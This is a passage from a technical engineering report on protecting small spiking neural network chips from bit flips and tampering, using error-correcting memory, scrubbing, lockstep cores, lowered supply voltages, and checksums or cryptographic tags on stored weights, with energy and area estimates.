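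A lock on learning can save energy if it stops the learning circuit as well as blocking its writes. Based on ReckOn's published energy ranges for learning and inference, stopping the circuit could cut the energy per time step by roughly 60 to 76%, if the ends of the two ranges correspond. A lock that only blocks writes saves much less, because the chip still calculates updates and then discards them.

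The lock must cover every path that can write to the weight memory. ReckOn's serial port can also write its weights, so locking only the learning circuit would leave them exposed. Locking both protects the weights from mistaken writes by the host, but the host then needs a controlled unlock or a reset before it can load new ones. The lock doesn't prevent bits from flipping inside the memory, or analog weights from drifting as their stored charge or resistance changes.

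Locking the weights preserves any mistakes the network has already learned, so the device needs a stored good copy to restore if the weights went wrong before the lock. A locked network also cannot adjust to an ageing sensor, a shifted electrode or a change in the wearer's habits. This loss is negligible during a test lasting a few seconds, but over months it could make the network less safe than one that still learns. A permanent lock therefore suits stable tasks. Other devices need supervised periods in which they can adapt, perhaps with an algorithm that limits how fast the weights change.

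## Error-correcting memory and duplicated processor cores

A stray particle can flip a bit in the weight memory even when learning is locked. An error-correcting code (ECC) adds check bits to each word so that the memory can repair a flipped bit the next time it reads that word. The usual code on small chips, SECDED (single-error correction, double-error detection), corrects any single wrong bit in a word and detects any two.

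### How check bits locate an error

The common Hsiao version of the code assigns each data bit its own pattern of $r$ ones and zeros, where $r$ is the number of check bits. Each place in the pattern corresponds to one check, and a one there means the data bit takes part in that check. Each check bit records whether the data bits in its check add up to an odd or an even number. On each read, a decoder repeats the checks. If a single data bit has flipped, the checks that fail are exactly those marked by ones in its pattern, so the decoder can identify the bit and flip it back.

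Every pattern contains an odd number of ones, which lets the decoder detect double errors. Suppose the top bit of a weight has the pattern 11100 and the next bit has 11010. If only the top bit flips, the first three checks fail. If both flip, the first two checks change twice and pass, while the third and fourth fail. No single bit has a pattern with two ones, so the decoder detects the error but cannot locate the flipped bits.

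Patterns with only one 1 belong to the check bits themselves. Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, count the patterns left over for data, which limit a word to $N$ data bits:

$$N \le 2^{r-1} - r$$

Five check bits can protect at most 11 data bits, seven can protect 57 and eight can protect 120. The code therefore needs one more check bit each time the word length doubles between 8 and 64 bits. The table applies this to the 31,744 one-byte recurrent weights of Xylo Audio 3.

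| Data bits per word | Check bits | Extra storage | Extra memory for the weights | Bits read per weight, if all are needed | Bits moved to change one weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 62.5% | 19.8 kB | 13 | 13 |
| 16 | 6 | 37.5% | 11.9 kB | 11 | 44 |
| 32 | 7 | 22% | 6.9 kB | 9.75 | 78 |
| 64 | 8 | 12.5% | 4.0 kB | 9 | 144 |

### Reading wide words and changing small weights

Wide memory words suit a network that only runs inference. When a neuron fires, the chip needs the weights of all its outgoing connections, and if these are stored side by side, one wide read fetches four or eight of them. *Non-uniform Memory Partitioning For Low-Power Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) finds that reading weights tends to dominate a spiking chip's power use, so the extra error-correction bits still matter.

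If half of Xylo Audio 2's 291 microwatts of dynamic power goes into reading weights, and read energy is proportional to the number of bits, protecting 32-bit words would add roughly 32 microwatts, or 6% of the 507 microwatts the chip draws in continuous use. Protecting each byte separately would add roughly 91 microwatts, or 18%, and protecting 64-bit words would add roughly 18 microwatts, or under 4%. The extra memory cells also leak current when the chip is idle.

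Learning reverses the advantage. The check bits of a 32-bit word depend on all four weights in it, so to change one weight, the chip has to read the whole word, correct it, replace one byte, calculate new check bits and write everything back. This read-modify-write moves 78 bits, while an unprotected memory with byte-wide writes would move eight. The chip also has to stop if the read finds a double error, because new check bits would make the damaged word look valid.

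Writes smaller than a full word add little overhead on an ordinary processor, which seldom makes them, but they can be routine on a chip that learns. Some of that overhead would exist even without error correction, since a learning circuit usually has to read the old weight before adjusting it. A circuit that updates four neighbouring weights together and writes the whole word needs no extra memory access. The overhead is largest for learning rules that change single weights scattered across the memory.

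Neuron state is a poor candidate for ECC. The chip rewrites it at every time step, so it would use energy to recompute the check bits each time, only to correct errors that mostly decay on their own. ECC should protect weights, thresholds and routing tables first.

A designer could also protect only the bits that matter most. Mubarik and colleagues at the chip company AMD flipped bits in 16 ordinary neural networks and found that the lowest few bits of a floating-point number could stay unprotected with less than 1% loss in quality. They still keep full ECC on weights and integers. Partial protection would save little storage for small integer weights, because protecting only the upper half of each weight in a group of eight one-byte weights takes seven check bits, while protecting every bit takes eight.

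### Scrubbing

ECC repairs a word only when something reads it. A rarely used weight can hold one flipped bit for months, and if another bit in the same word flips, the code can no longer repair the word. A scrubber prevents this build-up by reading every word in turn, correcting single errors and writing the result back.

In *Trikarenos*, Rogenmoser, Wiese and colleagues (2024) tested scrubbers on the 28 nm ETH Zurich microcontroller of the same name, which has 256 KiB of memory in eight banks. Each bank has its own scrubber, which pauses whenever the processor uses the bank, so it never delays the program. The scrubbers corrected all 18,786 single-bit memory errors that occurred in a neutron beam and all 8,249 that occurred in a proton beam.

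The right scrubbing rate depends on how often bits flip. In the proton beam, each scrubber had to finish a pass every 408 milliseconds to keep up with the flips. At a typical ground-level flux of 20 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, the team's neutron measurements imply that a memory the size of Xylo's 124 KB would suffer one flip in about 520 years. A million such devices would together suffer about five flips a day. The team measured at 0.9 volts, and cells at a lower voltage hold less charge and flip more easily.

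One scrubbing pass a day is therefore more than enough at ground level. Xylo's memory holds about 32,000 words of 32 bits, so a full pass would use 0.3 microjoules, assuming 10 picojoules per read. Even a pass every second would draw 0.3 microwatts. If the memory sleeps between decisions, the scrubber can run when the chip wakes for an inference.

Spacecraft need more frequent passes. Rogenmoser, Tortorella and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Modular Redundancy*, cite about one error per ten million bits per day for 65 nm chips in space, which would mean a bit flip in Xylo's memory about every ten days. Designers are considering such uses, and *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) describes neutron tests that measured how bit flips in weights and neuron state affect the accuracy of ODIN, a spiking processor that learns on the chip.

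Scrubbing can't help when one particle flips two neighbouring cells at once. Designers therefore interleave the bits of different words, so that a double flip leaves one correctable error in each word. In the model Mubarik and colleagues used, two-way interleaving corrected all such double flips but took about 2.2 times the area of the plain code. These protections don't stop deliberate tampering, because an attacker can write a false weight together with matching check bits.

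### Lockstep cores and their voters

ECC protects stored data, but a processor can also make errors while it calculates. In two-core lockstep, both cores receive the same inputs and run the same program, and a comparator compares their outputs every clock cycle. A mismatch shows that one core is wrong but doesn't identify which, so the device has to stop, reset or return to a saved state.

With three cores, a voter passes on whatever at least two of them agree on. For each output bit it computes

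$$m = ab \lor ac \lor bc$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the three cores' outputs. The program carries on without interruption, but the faulty core still holds wrong values in its registers. On Trikarenos, the cores then save their registers to memory through the voter, which removes the error, and all three reload the same state. This takes about 600 cycles, or 4.8 microseconds at 125 MHz. At the 6.25 MHz clock of Xylo Audio 2 it would take 96 microseconds, about a thousandth of the time that the fastest watchdog reset described earlier needs.

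Lockstep cannot detect errors in the data or code that the cores share. If memory delivers a corrupted weight, or the program contains a bug, all three cores produce the same wrong answer. Lockstep on a host processor also does not protect against faults in the neuron circuits of the spiking array beside it.

The voter is another weakness because there is usually only one. If it outputs a wrong bit, later circuits have no other result to check it against, even when all three cores are correct. Voters are small and seldom hit, but every output of the processor passes through them.

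### Protecting a small microcontroller step by step

Rogenmoser, Sauter and colleagues (2026), in *Who Checks the Checker?*, worked out how much each layer of protection adds to croc, an open-source microcontroller about as simple as a host for a spiking chip would be. Croc has one 32-bit RISC-V core, 16 KiB of memory, a timer, a serial port and general-purpose pins. The team laid out six versions in a 130 nm process and simulated 100,000 faults in each version for each type of test. During the tests, the chip sent text over its serial port, toggled its pins and ran a standard processor benchmark.

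| Version | Area | Relative area | Maximum clock | Failures from register faults | Failures from logic faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 1.057 mm² | 1.00 | 112 MHz | 12.28% | 4.70% |
| ECC memory | 1.286 mm² | 1.22 | 108 MHz | 11.63% | 4.31% |
| ECC and three cores | 1.758 mm² | 1.66 | 95 MHz | 1.86% | 0.75% |
| The same with protected interconnect | 2.171 mm² | 2.05 | 65 MHz | Below 1.86% | Below 0.75% |
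| Full protection | 2.867 mm² | 2.71 | 62 MHz | None | 0.12% |
| Blanket triplication | 3.676 mm² | 3.48 | 70 MHz | None | 0.12% |

The failure rates in the table leave out faults in the memory. When the researchers injected faults across the whole chip, ECC alone cut failures from 12.54% to 0.35%. Memory holds over 90% of the chip's bits, so most of those faults were in memory, which ECC protects. In the unprotected version, another 83% of the faults did not disturb the run but left wrong data in memory that a later run could have used.

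Outside the memory, ECC made almost no difference. The failure rate fell slightly, from 12.28% to 11.63%, because some faults hit the registers that ECC added, where they did no harm. Extra cores lower the rate in the same way, but by more, and the larger chip is also hit by more particles. Multiplying the failure rate by the number of registers accounts for this, and gives the equivalent of 628 vulnerable registers in the unprotected chip, 611 with ECC and 174 with three cores. Adding the cores therefore made the chip about 3.5 times less likely to fail from a register fault, rather than the 6.2 times calculated from the failure rates alone.

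#### Where the area goes

The ECC version stores 22% more bits, but its memory blocks take up 35% more area (0.714 mm², up from 0.528 mm²), presumably because the available blocks come in fixed sizes. The coding logic, scrubber and error counters took another 0.043 mm², or about 5,900 gate equivalents. Two more cores at 0.211 mm² each account for most of the next increase in area. The interconnect, which carries data between the cores, the memory and the peripherals, added 0.413 mm².

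Protecting the peripherals took more area than any other layer, at 0.696 mm², even though the original peripherals were very small. The block that drives the general-purpose pins grew to 6.2 times its original size because it consists mainly of registers, and each register needed three copies and its own voters. A designer of a sensor with few pins could leave out most of this circuitry.

Blanket triplication makes three copies of everything, including the memory, and puts voters after every register. It took 28% more area than the tailored full protection and stopped no more faults. It also has no scrubber, so errors in one copy of the memory could build up.

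On a chip like ReckOn, 5,900 GE of logic would cover about 0.003 mm² at the density assumed earlier. The check bits would add 22% to ReckOn's 138 kB of storage, which at the memory density of Trikarenos would take roughly 0.05 mm², or 12% of the core.

#### Speed and the missing power figures

Fault-free runs took the same number of clock cycles in all versions. The maximum clock frequency fell from 112 to 62 MHz because encoders, decoders and voters lengthen the slowest signal path. Most of this drop came from the interconnect, where addresses and data pass through several coding steps within one cycle.

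The lower maximum clock speed would not slow a host that runs at 10 MHz, but it could still increase the host's energy use. A circuit that can reach 112 MHz has timing slack at 60 MHz, which a designer can use to lower the supply voltage. The fully protected version has almost no slack at that speed. The paper reports area and speed but not power, so the size of this effect on croc is still unknown.

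#### Checking the voters

With three cores but an ordinary interconnect, 16.33% of faults injected directly into the outputs of the voters and ECC decoders caused a failure, and another 1.59% left hidden errors. This failure rate is higher than that of the unprotected chip under random faults, although voters make up only a small part of the area.

The protected interconnect closes this gap by overlapping the two methods. Each core encodes its own output with check bits before the vote, and the voter compares the encoded versions. If the voter outputs a wrong bit, the next decoder corrects the single-bit error. If one core's encoder fails, the voter detects that its output differs from the other two. Failures fell to 0.26%, all on a status signal that goes straight to a pin. The memory uses the same code, so it can store the encoded word as it arrives.

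### Measured power in lockstep

Trikarenos provides the power measurements that the croc study lacks. In an earlier paper also titled *Trikarenos*, Rogenmoser and Benini (2023) measured the finished chip's power while it multiplied matrices at 250 MHz and 0.9 volts.

| Mode | Power | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage only | 2.4 mW | – |
| Idle | 4.9 mW | – |
| One core working | 10.3 mW | 3.6 billion |
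| Three cores in lockstep | 15.7 mW | 2.4 billion |
| Three cores on separate work | 19.7 mW | 5.6 billion |

Running the three cores in lockstep adds 5.4 milliwatts, or 52% of the chip's power with one core working. Power above idle doubles from 5.4 to 10.8 milliwatts, rather than tripling, because the cores share one memory and make one set of accesses to it. (The paper gives a ratio of 2.8, which doesn't match these figures.) Every mode uses the error-correcting memory, so the measurements don't show how much power the check bits use.

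Newer low-power processors would reduce the power that the extra cores draw. In *A RISC-V MCU with adaptive reverse body bias and ultra-low-power retention mode*, Bauer, Stolba and colleagues (2023) measured 4.8 microwatts per megahertz for a complete 22 nm microcontroller at 50 MHz. Two more cores of that kind would add at most 480 microwatts at that speed, which is still about as much as the whole Pulsar chip typically draws.

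Extra cores use little energy while they sleep, so the power they add depends on how often the host wakes. If those two cores worked 1% of the time, they would average under 5 microwatts plus leakage. In the earlier watchdog example, a host used 13 microjoules each time it woke to send a refresh. A 52% increase raises this to about 20 microjoules, which adds about 7 microwatts if the host wakes every second.

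Whether the extra power is justified depends on the type of fault. The neutron beam gave Trikarenos as many neutrons as it would receive in 3.9 million years at ground level. That exposure produced 18,786 memory errors, while the voters caught 13 errors in the cores, or one per 300,000 years at ground level. No neutron crashed the chip, but the proton beam crashed it once, through the unprotected debug module. At ground level, ECC therefore removes nearly all the particle errors in such a chip, and lockstep removes very few more while increasing power by half.

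Lockstep is easier to justify as protection against defects and wear. A failed transistor in one core causes repeated mismatches, and the voter rejects that core's output each time. Some safety standards also require a second core regardless of radiation levels. But a dip in a shared power supply can disturb all the cores in the same way, and comparing their outputs won't detect the error.

In simulations of Trikarenos, none of the 34,524 faults injected into the cores caused a failure. Elsewhere on the chip, 904 faults caused failures, and 73% of those faults were in the unprotected interconnect. Adding a third core while leaving the interconnect unprotected would therefore be a poor use of a small power budget.

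### Lockstep only when needed

Trikarenos can release its cores from lockstep while it runs, so the checking uses power only during critical work. Running one core instead of three cuts power by about a third. A voice lock could run a single core while it collects audio and turn on lockstep for the few milliseconds it takes to compute whether to unlock the door.

*Hybrid Modular Redundancy*, by Rogenmoser, Tortorella and co-authors, presents a 12-core cluster, laid out in 22 nm, that can group its cores in twos or threes. In simulation, entering three-core lockstep took 410 cycles and leaving it took 23. Together these take 43 microseconds at 10 MHz, which is negligible if the cluster switches once a second but not if it switches between every two spikes.

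In the same design, software takes 363 cycles to resynchronize a faulty core. A hardware unit that backs up the registers every cycle does it in 24 cycles, but raises the added area from 1.3% to 9.4%. For a milliwatt host, 363 cycles is short enough, and the hardware backup would use power all the time.

The 1.3% covers only the comparators, voters and control logic, because the cores were already there for other work. Speed falls to 53% when the cores run in pairs and 36% in threes. Pulsar has only one RISC-V core, so the designer would have to add whole cores. Running a critical calculation twice on the same core and comparing the results would need less hardware. This doubles the energy of that calculation and catches most passing faults, but it misses permanent defects that give the same wrong answer both times.

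Checking can also lag behind the main program. *FlexStep* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) records a core's starting state and memory accesses so that another core can replay the work when it has time. This detected most errors within about 20 microseconds and nearly all within 50. In a four-core design synthesized in 28 nm, the added hardware increased area by 2.21% and power by 2.89%, not counting the energy of the replay. The design draws half a watt, so the power increase is 14 milliwatts, which is more than Pulsar's maximum draw.

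Neural accelerators can similarly duplicate their arithmetic. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), a design for satellites, splits its processing elements into two halves that do the same work when redundancy is on. The job then uses 88 to 123% more energy because it takes nearly twice as long at slightly higher power. If the seizure detector on Xylo processed every window twice, its dynamic energy would also roughly double.

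Duplicating only the most vulnerable parts may be enough. *Timing Fragility Aware Selective Hardening of RISCV Soft Processors* (2026) reports that selective duplication on a programmable chip (FPGA) added 23% area and 9% dynamic power. Selective triplication added 58% area and 22% dynamic power, and achieved a reliability score of 0.82. Triplicating the full core raised the score only to 0.93 and took about 180% more area. These percentages won't carry over to custom silicon, because FPGAs differ too much from it, but 9% is a more realistic target for a small host than the 52% of full lockstep.

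### Paying for protection with a lower voltage

Error correction could offset the energy it uses if it let the memory run at a lower voltage. Designers normally keep the supply voltage high enough for the weakest memory cell on the chip to work. With error correction, they can lower it and correct the errors from the few cells that fail. Dynamic energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage by 10% cuts dynamic energy by 19%.

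The saving first has to cover the check bits. If the energy of a read is proportional to the number of bits, memory with $N$ data bits and $r$ check bits per word breaks even at

$$\frac{V'}{V} = \sqrt{\frac{N}{N+r}}$$

For 32-bit words the voltage has to fall by 9%, for 64-bit words by 6%, and for single bytes by 22%.

How far the voltage can be lowered depends on how quickly cells start to fail. Mubarik and colleagues estimate that at 10% below the lowest error-free voltage, one cell in 10,000 fails and the energy per cell drops by 20%. At that point, protected 32-bit words would use 2.5% less energy than unprotected ones at the higher voltage, 64-bit words would use 10% less, and single bytes would use 30% more. The coding logic would probably use as much energy as the 32-bit words save.

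Measurements on programmable chips look more favourable. In *Evaluating Built-in ECC of FPGA on-chip Memories*, Salami, Unsal and Cristal Kestelman (2019) ran a neural network on commercial FPGAs at voltages below the safe level. The built-in ECC could correct over 90% of the resulting faults and detect another 7%, and memory power fell by 40% with negligible loss of accuracy. Those chips contain the check bits even when ECC is unused. If a new design had to add 22% more bits to get the same result, the saving would shrink to about 27%.

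#### Using up the safety margin

Faults caused by low voltage behave differently from those caused by particle strikes. *BERRY* (2023), which uses measurements of a 14 nm memory chip, reports that a weak cell fails on every read and that a word can contain several weak cells. Scrubbing doesn't repair a weak cell, because the cell fails again after the rewrite.

With 32-bit words, the weights of Xylo Audio 3 and their check bits would fill about 310,000 cells. If one cell in 10,000 is weak, 31 words contain a permanent error, and about one chip in 17 has a word with two, which the code can't correct. At one weak cell in 1,000, nearly every chip would have several uncorrectable words, and 4% of all words would have a weak cell. The code can correct only one error per word, so a particle strike on another cell in one of those words produces an uncorrectable error. Using ECC to save energy therefore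 reduces its protection against particle strikes.

Mubarik and colleagues avoid this conflict by lowering the voltage only for the least important bits of each number. They model a 17% reduction in read energy, not counting the circuits that connect the two voltages. They report a net saving of 6.3 femtojoules per access, which is under 1% of the access energy by their figures, and a 4% increase in memory area.

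In *ReSpawn*, Putra, Hanif and Shafique (2021) argued that ECC and triplication add too much overhead, and proposed an alternative for spiking networks. Engineers first test each chip to find its weak cells. The memory then rotates the bits of each weight so that the important ones are stored in good cells. In simulations with handwritten digits, this raised accuracy by up to 70% without retraining, compared with an unprotected network with the same faults.

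The energy evidence is weaker. *ReSpawn* estimates an overhead of 2 to 12% from the power of a graphics card that ran the simulation, not from a spiking chip. Each rotation also has to be recorded. Storing a three-bit setting for every one-byte weight would take 37.5% more memory, so a real chip would need a short list of bad addresses or one setting for a whole block. Rotation only helps with known weak cells, so a particle can still flip the top bit of any weight.

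A follow-up, *EnforceSNN* (2023), reports that running external memory chips at reduced voltage cuts their energy use by up to 84.9%. This saving does not apply to Xylo and ReckOn, which store their weights on the chip.

#### Detecting late signals

Logic fails at low voltage because signals arrive too late, and a circuit can detect that too. *Marsellus* (2023) describes a 22 nm AI chip that adds a second register to the 1% of signal paths with the least time to spare. The second register receives the same signal slightly later. If the two registers hold different values, the path is close to failing, and the chip speeds up its transistors by adjusting a bias voltage under them. This takes about 0.66 microseconds and happens before any real error.

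In measurements at 400 MHz, the monitors allowed the supply to fall from 0.74 to 0.65 volts and cut power by 16%, while the bias generator added 0.4%. This is the clearest measured case of a protective circuit that saves more power than it uses, and it also guards against slow ageing. But Marsellus draws 123 milliwatts, so 0.4% is about half a milliwatt, as much as Pulsar typically draws in total. The generator covers 0.039 mm², which is nearly 9% of the size of ReckOn's core. A milliwatt chip would need a much smaller version.

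Small chips also have less room to lower their voltage. Dropping Marsellus to 0.65 volts cut its power by 30% when it started from its nominal 0.8 volts, nearly twice the saving when it started from 0.74 volts, and ReckOn already runs at 0.5 volts. A chip that starts at a low voltage can still save energy. *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization* (2026) reports energy gains of 18 to 20% for an accelerator design compared with a 0.5-volt baseline.

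Shortening the weights is a safer way to offset the overhead of ECC. *GAVINA* (2025) concludes that storing numbers with fewer bits saves far more energy than lowering the voltage. If a task still works with four-bit weights, the memory shrinks by half, and even with check bits on every 32-bit word it holds 39% fewer bits than the unprotected eight-bit original. The code also remains fully available to correct real faults. The smaller network needs this protection more, because a single bit flip does more damage, relative to the weight's range, when the weight is shorter.

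## Checksums and cryptographic checks on stored weights

ECC only tests whether a word of memory agrees with its own check bits. If someone loads the weights of the wrong network, or a copy altered to accept a burglar's voice, the memory calculates valid check bits for every word and ECC detects no error. The same happens when a software bug or a write through an open debug port changes a weight that should have stayed fixed.

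The code can also fail when several bits in one word flip. With three flips, the failed checks often match the pattern that a single flip in a fourth, healthy bit would produce. The decoder then flips that bit too and reports a successful repair. By a rough count, this happens about 60% of the time in a 32-bit word with seven check bits. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, found the same problem in a stronger code that repairs two errors per block. When a block held three errors, the decoder made a wrong repair 47% of the time without raising an alarm.

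To find such faults, a device can calculate a short value from all the weights and compare it with a reference value.

### From checksums to signatures

The simplest check is a checksum, such as a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which is the remainder after a special kind of division. A 32-bit CRC takes four bytes and misses about one random corruption in 4.3 billion. A checksum can catch accidental changes and wrong files, but it does not protect against attackers because it uses no key, so anyone who changes the weights can calculate a new checksum to match.

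A cryptographic hash, usually 32 bytes long, makes it practically impossible to find different weights that give the same value. Because the hash needs no key, an attacker can calculate it for altered weights, so the reference hash has to be stored where the attacker can't write, such as in fuses, read-only memory or a locked register. At the six gate equivalents (GE) per stored bit assumed earlier, a 256-bit register takes about 1,500 GE.

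Shortening the hash weakens it. *Crossfire* (2025), a defence for graph neural networks, stores a four-byte hash for each layer. Four bytes are more than enough to detect random bit flips, but an attacker who can replace a whole layer needs only about 4.3 billion attempts to find a harmful layer with the right hash, which an ordinary computer can do.

An attacker without the secret key can't calculate a valid authentication tag, so the tag, typically 16 bytes, can sit beside the weights in unprotected flash. The key has to stay inside the chip, in fuses or protected memory. A chip can also derive the key from small manufacturing differences, using a physical unclonable function. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues, 2026) reviews these functions along with other security circuits. Old weights with their old tag would still pass the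 check, so the tag should also cover a version number, which the device compares with a counter that can only go up.

A digital signature removes the need for a shared secret. The manufacturer signs each update with a private key that never leaves its premises, and the device checks the signature with a public key. An attacker who breaks open one device therefore can't use its contents to forge updates for the others. The public key doesn't have to be secret, but it must be stored in memory that an attacker can't change.

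### Checking a signature at start-up

Signatures take much more energy than tags. *An Energy-Efficient Reconfigurable DTLS Cryptographic Engine for Securing Internet-of-Things Applications* (Banerjee, Wright and colleagues, 2019) reports measurements of a 65 nm chip with hardware for elliptic-curve signatures. The main step took 12 milliseconds and 6.5 microjoules at 16 MHz. Checking a signature normally takes two such steps, or about 24 milliseconds and 13 microjoules. The hardware occupies 65,500 GE, which at 0.5 µm² per gate would be about 7% of the area of ReckOn's core.

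In software on the same chip, one step and its preparation took 8.5 seconds and used 4.2 millijoules, so a full signature check could take 17 seconds. That processor has no multiply instruction, and many host microcontrollers would be much faster. Even so, a robot shouldn't have to repeat a slow check every time its watchdog resets it.

The device can check the signature once, when an update arrives, and then calculate its own tag for the new weights. After later resets it only has to check the tag, so the slow signature check doesn't delay recovery. The device needs its own secret key to calculate and check the tag.

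### How Ascon calculates a tag

Ascon is a family of cryptographic algorithms designed for small devices. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), published it as a standard in August 2025. Ascon keeps a 320-bit state, arranged as five 64-bit words, and scrambles it in rounds. Each round adds a constant, replaces every five-bit column using a fixed rule, and combines each word with shifted copies of itself (Mirigaldi, Piscopo and colleagues, 2025, *The Quest for Efficient ASCON Implementations*).

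To calculate a tag with Ascon-128, the device first mixes the key and a number called a nonce into the state and scrambles it. It then combines the weights with the state eight bytes at a time, running six rounds after each block. At the end it mixes in the key again and reads out a 16-byte tag. Ascon can authenticate the weights without encrypting them. The version number can serve as the nonce, as long as the device never uses it twice with the same key.

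An attacker who knows the weights still doesn't know the rest of the state, so they can't work out which second change would cancel the effect of the first. Ascon's hash function works similarly but has no key. It runs 12 rounds instead of six for every eight bytes, so it needs about twice the energy.

Ascon-MAC uses the same hardware but produces only tags. It takes in 32 bytes for every 12 rounds, so it needs half as many rounds per byte as Ascon-128, but it isn't one of the four algorithms in the 2025 standard. *FPGA Implementations of Message Authentication Codes based on Ascon-p* (Khairallah and Yadhunathan) compares six ways of building tags from Ascon's rounds.

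### Energy and area of small engines

The best measured figure for Ascon is 19 picojoules per byte (417 gigabits per joule), which Nguyen, Pham and Hoang (2024) report in *Implementation of ASCON Lightweight Cryptography for IoT Applications* for a chip made with an old 180 nm process and run at 1.0 volt and 2 MHz. The SHA-256 engine that Banerjee and colleagues measured uses 35 picojoules per byte. SHA-3, the successor to the SHA-2 family that includes SHA-256, has a 1,600-bit state, five times the size of Ascon's, so it needs many more registers.

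Ascon's *Implementations*, a page by the algorithm's designers, gives 108 cycles per byte for calculating a tag in software on a small RISC-V core. The table multiplies this by the measured energy per cycle of two processors, which is 40 picojoules for the 65 nm processor of Banerjee and colleagues and 4.8 picojoules for the 22 nm microcontroller of Bauer and colleagues. This calculation assumes that the cycle count is the same on both. The last column is the energy for the 31,744 bytes of recurrent weights in Xylo Audio 3, excluding the memory reads that are counted in the hardware rows.

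| Engine | Kind of figure | Logic | Cycles per byte | Energy per byte | Energy per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascon, one round per cycle | Measured energy, 180 nm, 2024 | 17,400 GE | 0.75 for a tag | 19 pJ | 0.61 µJ |
| SHA-256 | Measured, 65 nm, 2019 | 18,200 GE | 1.0 | 35 pJ | 1.1 µJ |
| AES-GCM, encryption with a tag | 65 nm chip, 2019 | 29,900 GE | 2.0 | 95 pJ | 3.0 µJ |
| Ascon, one bit at a time | Design figures in a 2023 survey | 3,750 GE | 384 | 5,700 pJ | 181 µJ |
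| Ascon tag in software, 22 nm | Calculated | None | 108 | 520 pJ | 17 µJ |
| Ascon tag in software, 65 nm | Calculated | None | 108 | 4,400 pJ | 139 µJ |

The smallest Ascon core uses almost 300 times as much energy per scan as the one that Nguyen and colleagues measured, because it handles one bit at a time and needs 512 cycles for each round. Its figures come from *A Comprehensive Survey on the Implementations, Attacks, and Countermeasures* (Kaur, Cintas Canto and colleagues, 2023). The survey lists the energy in microjoules per byte, but at the listed power each byte would then take more than six minutes, so the unit must be picojoules. The core is smaller by 13,650 GE, or about 0.007 mm² in a 28 nm process. It is a poor choice for a device that scans its weights every second, but a reasonable one for a device that checks them only at start-up and can wait several seconds.

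A newer process would reduce the energy further. Kaur and colleagues list a 25,100 GE core for a 28/32 nm process. The core uses 2.7 picojoules per byte for tags and 5.1 for hashes. These are design figures at 667 MHz, so they are less certain than the 180 nm measurement.

A co-processor is a compromise between software and a separate engine. According to Ascon's designers, adding 4,700 GE to a RISC-V core cuts the time to compute a tag from 108 to 2.1 cycles per byte. If each cycle still used 4.8 picojoules, a scan would take about 0.3 microjoules. The actual figure would be higher because the added logic also uses energy when it switches during those cycles.

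#### Keeping the key secret

An attacker who has the device can try to learn the key from small changes in its power consumption. Mirigaldi and colleagues describe an attack that recovered the key from about 50,000 power recordings of a hardware Ascon core. Attackers who had first studied a similar device needed a single recording to recover the key from one unprotected software version.

Hardware can hide these changes by splitting every secret value into random shares. In the designs that Kaur and colleagues list, this increases the smallest core from 3,750 to 9,190 GE and triples its energy per byte. Using the key as little as possible takes less area and energy. After checking the tag at start-up, the device can calculate an ordinary hash of the weights and store it in a locked register. Every later scan compares only hashes, so it reveals nothing about the key. Each device should also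 have a different key, so that a successful attack exposes only one device.

### How often to scan

At about 50 picojoules per byte, one scan of Xylo's recurrent weights would take 1.6 microjoules, so one scan a second would draw 1.6 microwatts. Calculating a tag with the measured Ascon core takes 0.61 microjoules. Reading 7,936 32-bit words, at the 10 picojoules per read assumed earlier, adds 0.08 microjoules, for a total of 0.69. A hash needs twice as many rounds as a tag, so a scan with a hash could take up to about 1.3 microjoules. The next table is for tags, and its software column uses the 22 nm microcontroller.

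| Scan interval and longest wait | Average wait | Ascon core | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 6.9 µW | 165 µW |
| 1 second | 0.5 seconds | 0.69 µW | 17 µW |
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.07 µW | 1.7 µW |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 0.01 µW | 0.3 µW |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | Under 0.001 µW | 0.005 µW |

Detection time also includes the scan itself, which takes the core about 12 milliseconds for a tag or 24 for a hash at 2 MHz and one round per cycle, not counting data transfer. One hardware scan a second would add 0.14% to the 507 microwatts that Xylo Audio 2 draws in continuous use, or 2% to a 34-microwatt budget. In software, the same scan would use almost half of the smaller budget.

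Scanning less often eventually stops saving much energy because the circuit still leaks power between scans. Mirigaldi and colleagues report that the 180 nm system draws less than a microwatt at 32 kHz, including 0.8 microwatts above leakage. Leakage could therefore be up to 0.2 microwatts, and at that level it would exceed the average power used by scans more than about four seconds apart. Transistors in newer processes usually leak more, so designers should cut the engine's power between scans.

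A scrubber can correct each word and then pass it to the hash engine. Each memory read serves both jobs, and a bit flip that the ECC can repair doesn't set off an alarm.

With one scan per second, a keyword spotter like Xylo Audio 2 can still make up to 44 inferences with damaged weights. This hardly matters for a wake word, but a lock could run a scan just before it opens the door. That uses less energy than frequent scanning and leaves almost no time for a fault to appear between the scan and the opening. A check also makes recovery slower. The fastest watchdog example earlier restored the device in 115 milliseconds, and calculating the tag in software at 16 MHz would add 215 milliseconds. A hardware engine can process the bytes as they arrive from flash, which adds almost no delay.

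### Checking weights as the network uses them

An attacker who changes the weights between scans and then restores them can avoid detection. Researchers have therefore built detectors that check weights each time the network loads them. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) describes an early one, designed against attacks that use the network's gradients to find the bits that do the most damage when flipped. Ten such flips cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image classifier, from about 70% to 0.18%. On a typical network, 100 random flips reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

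These attacks nearly always flip the top bit of a weight, which changes an eight-bit weight by 128. RADAR uses this to keep its checks tiny. It adds up the weights in a group, with a secret key deciding which ones to subtract instead, and stores only two bits of the total $M$:

$$S_A = \lfloor M/256 \rfloor \bmod 2, \qquad S_B = \lfloor M/128 \rfloor \bmod 2$$

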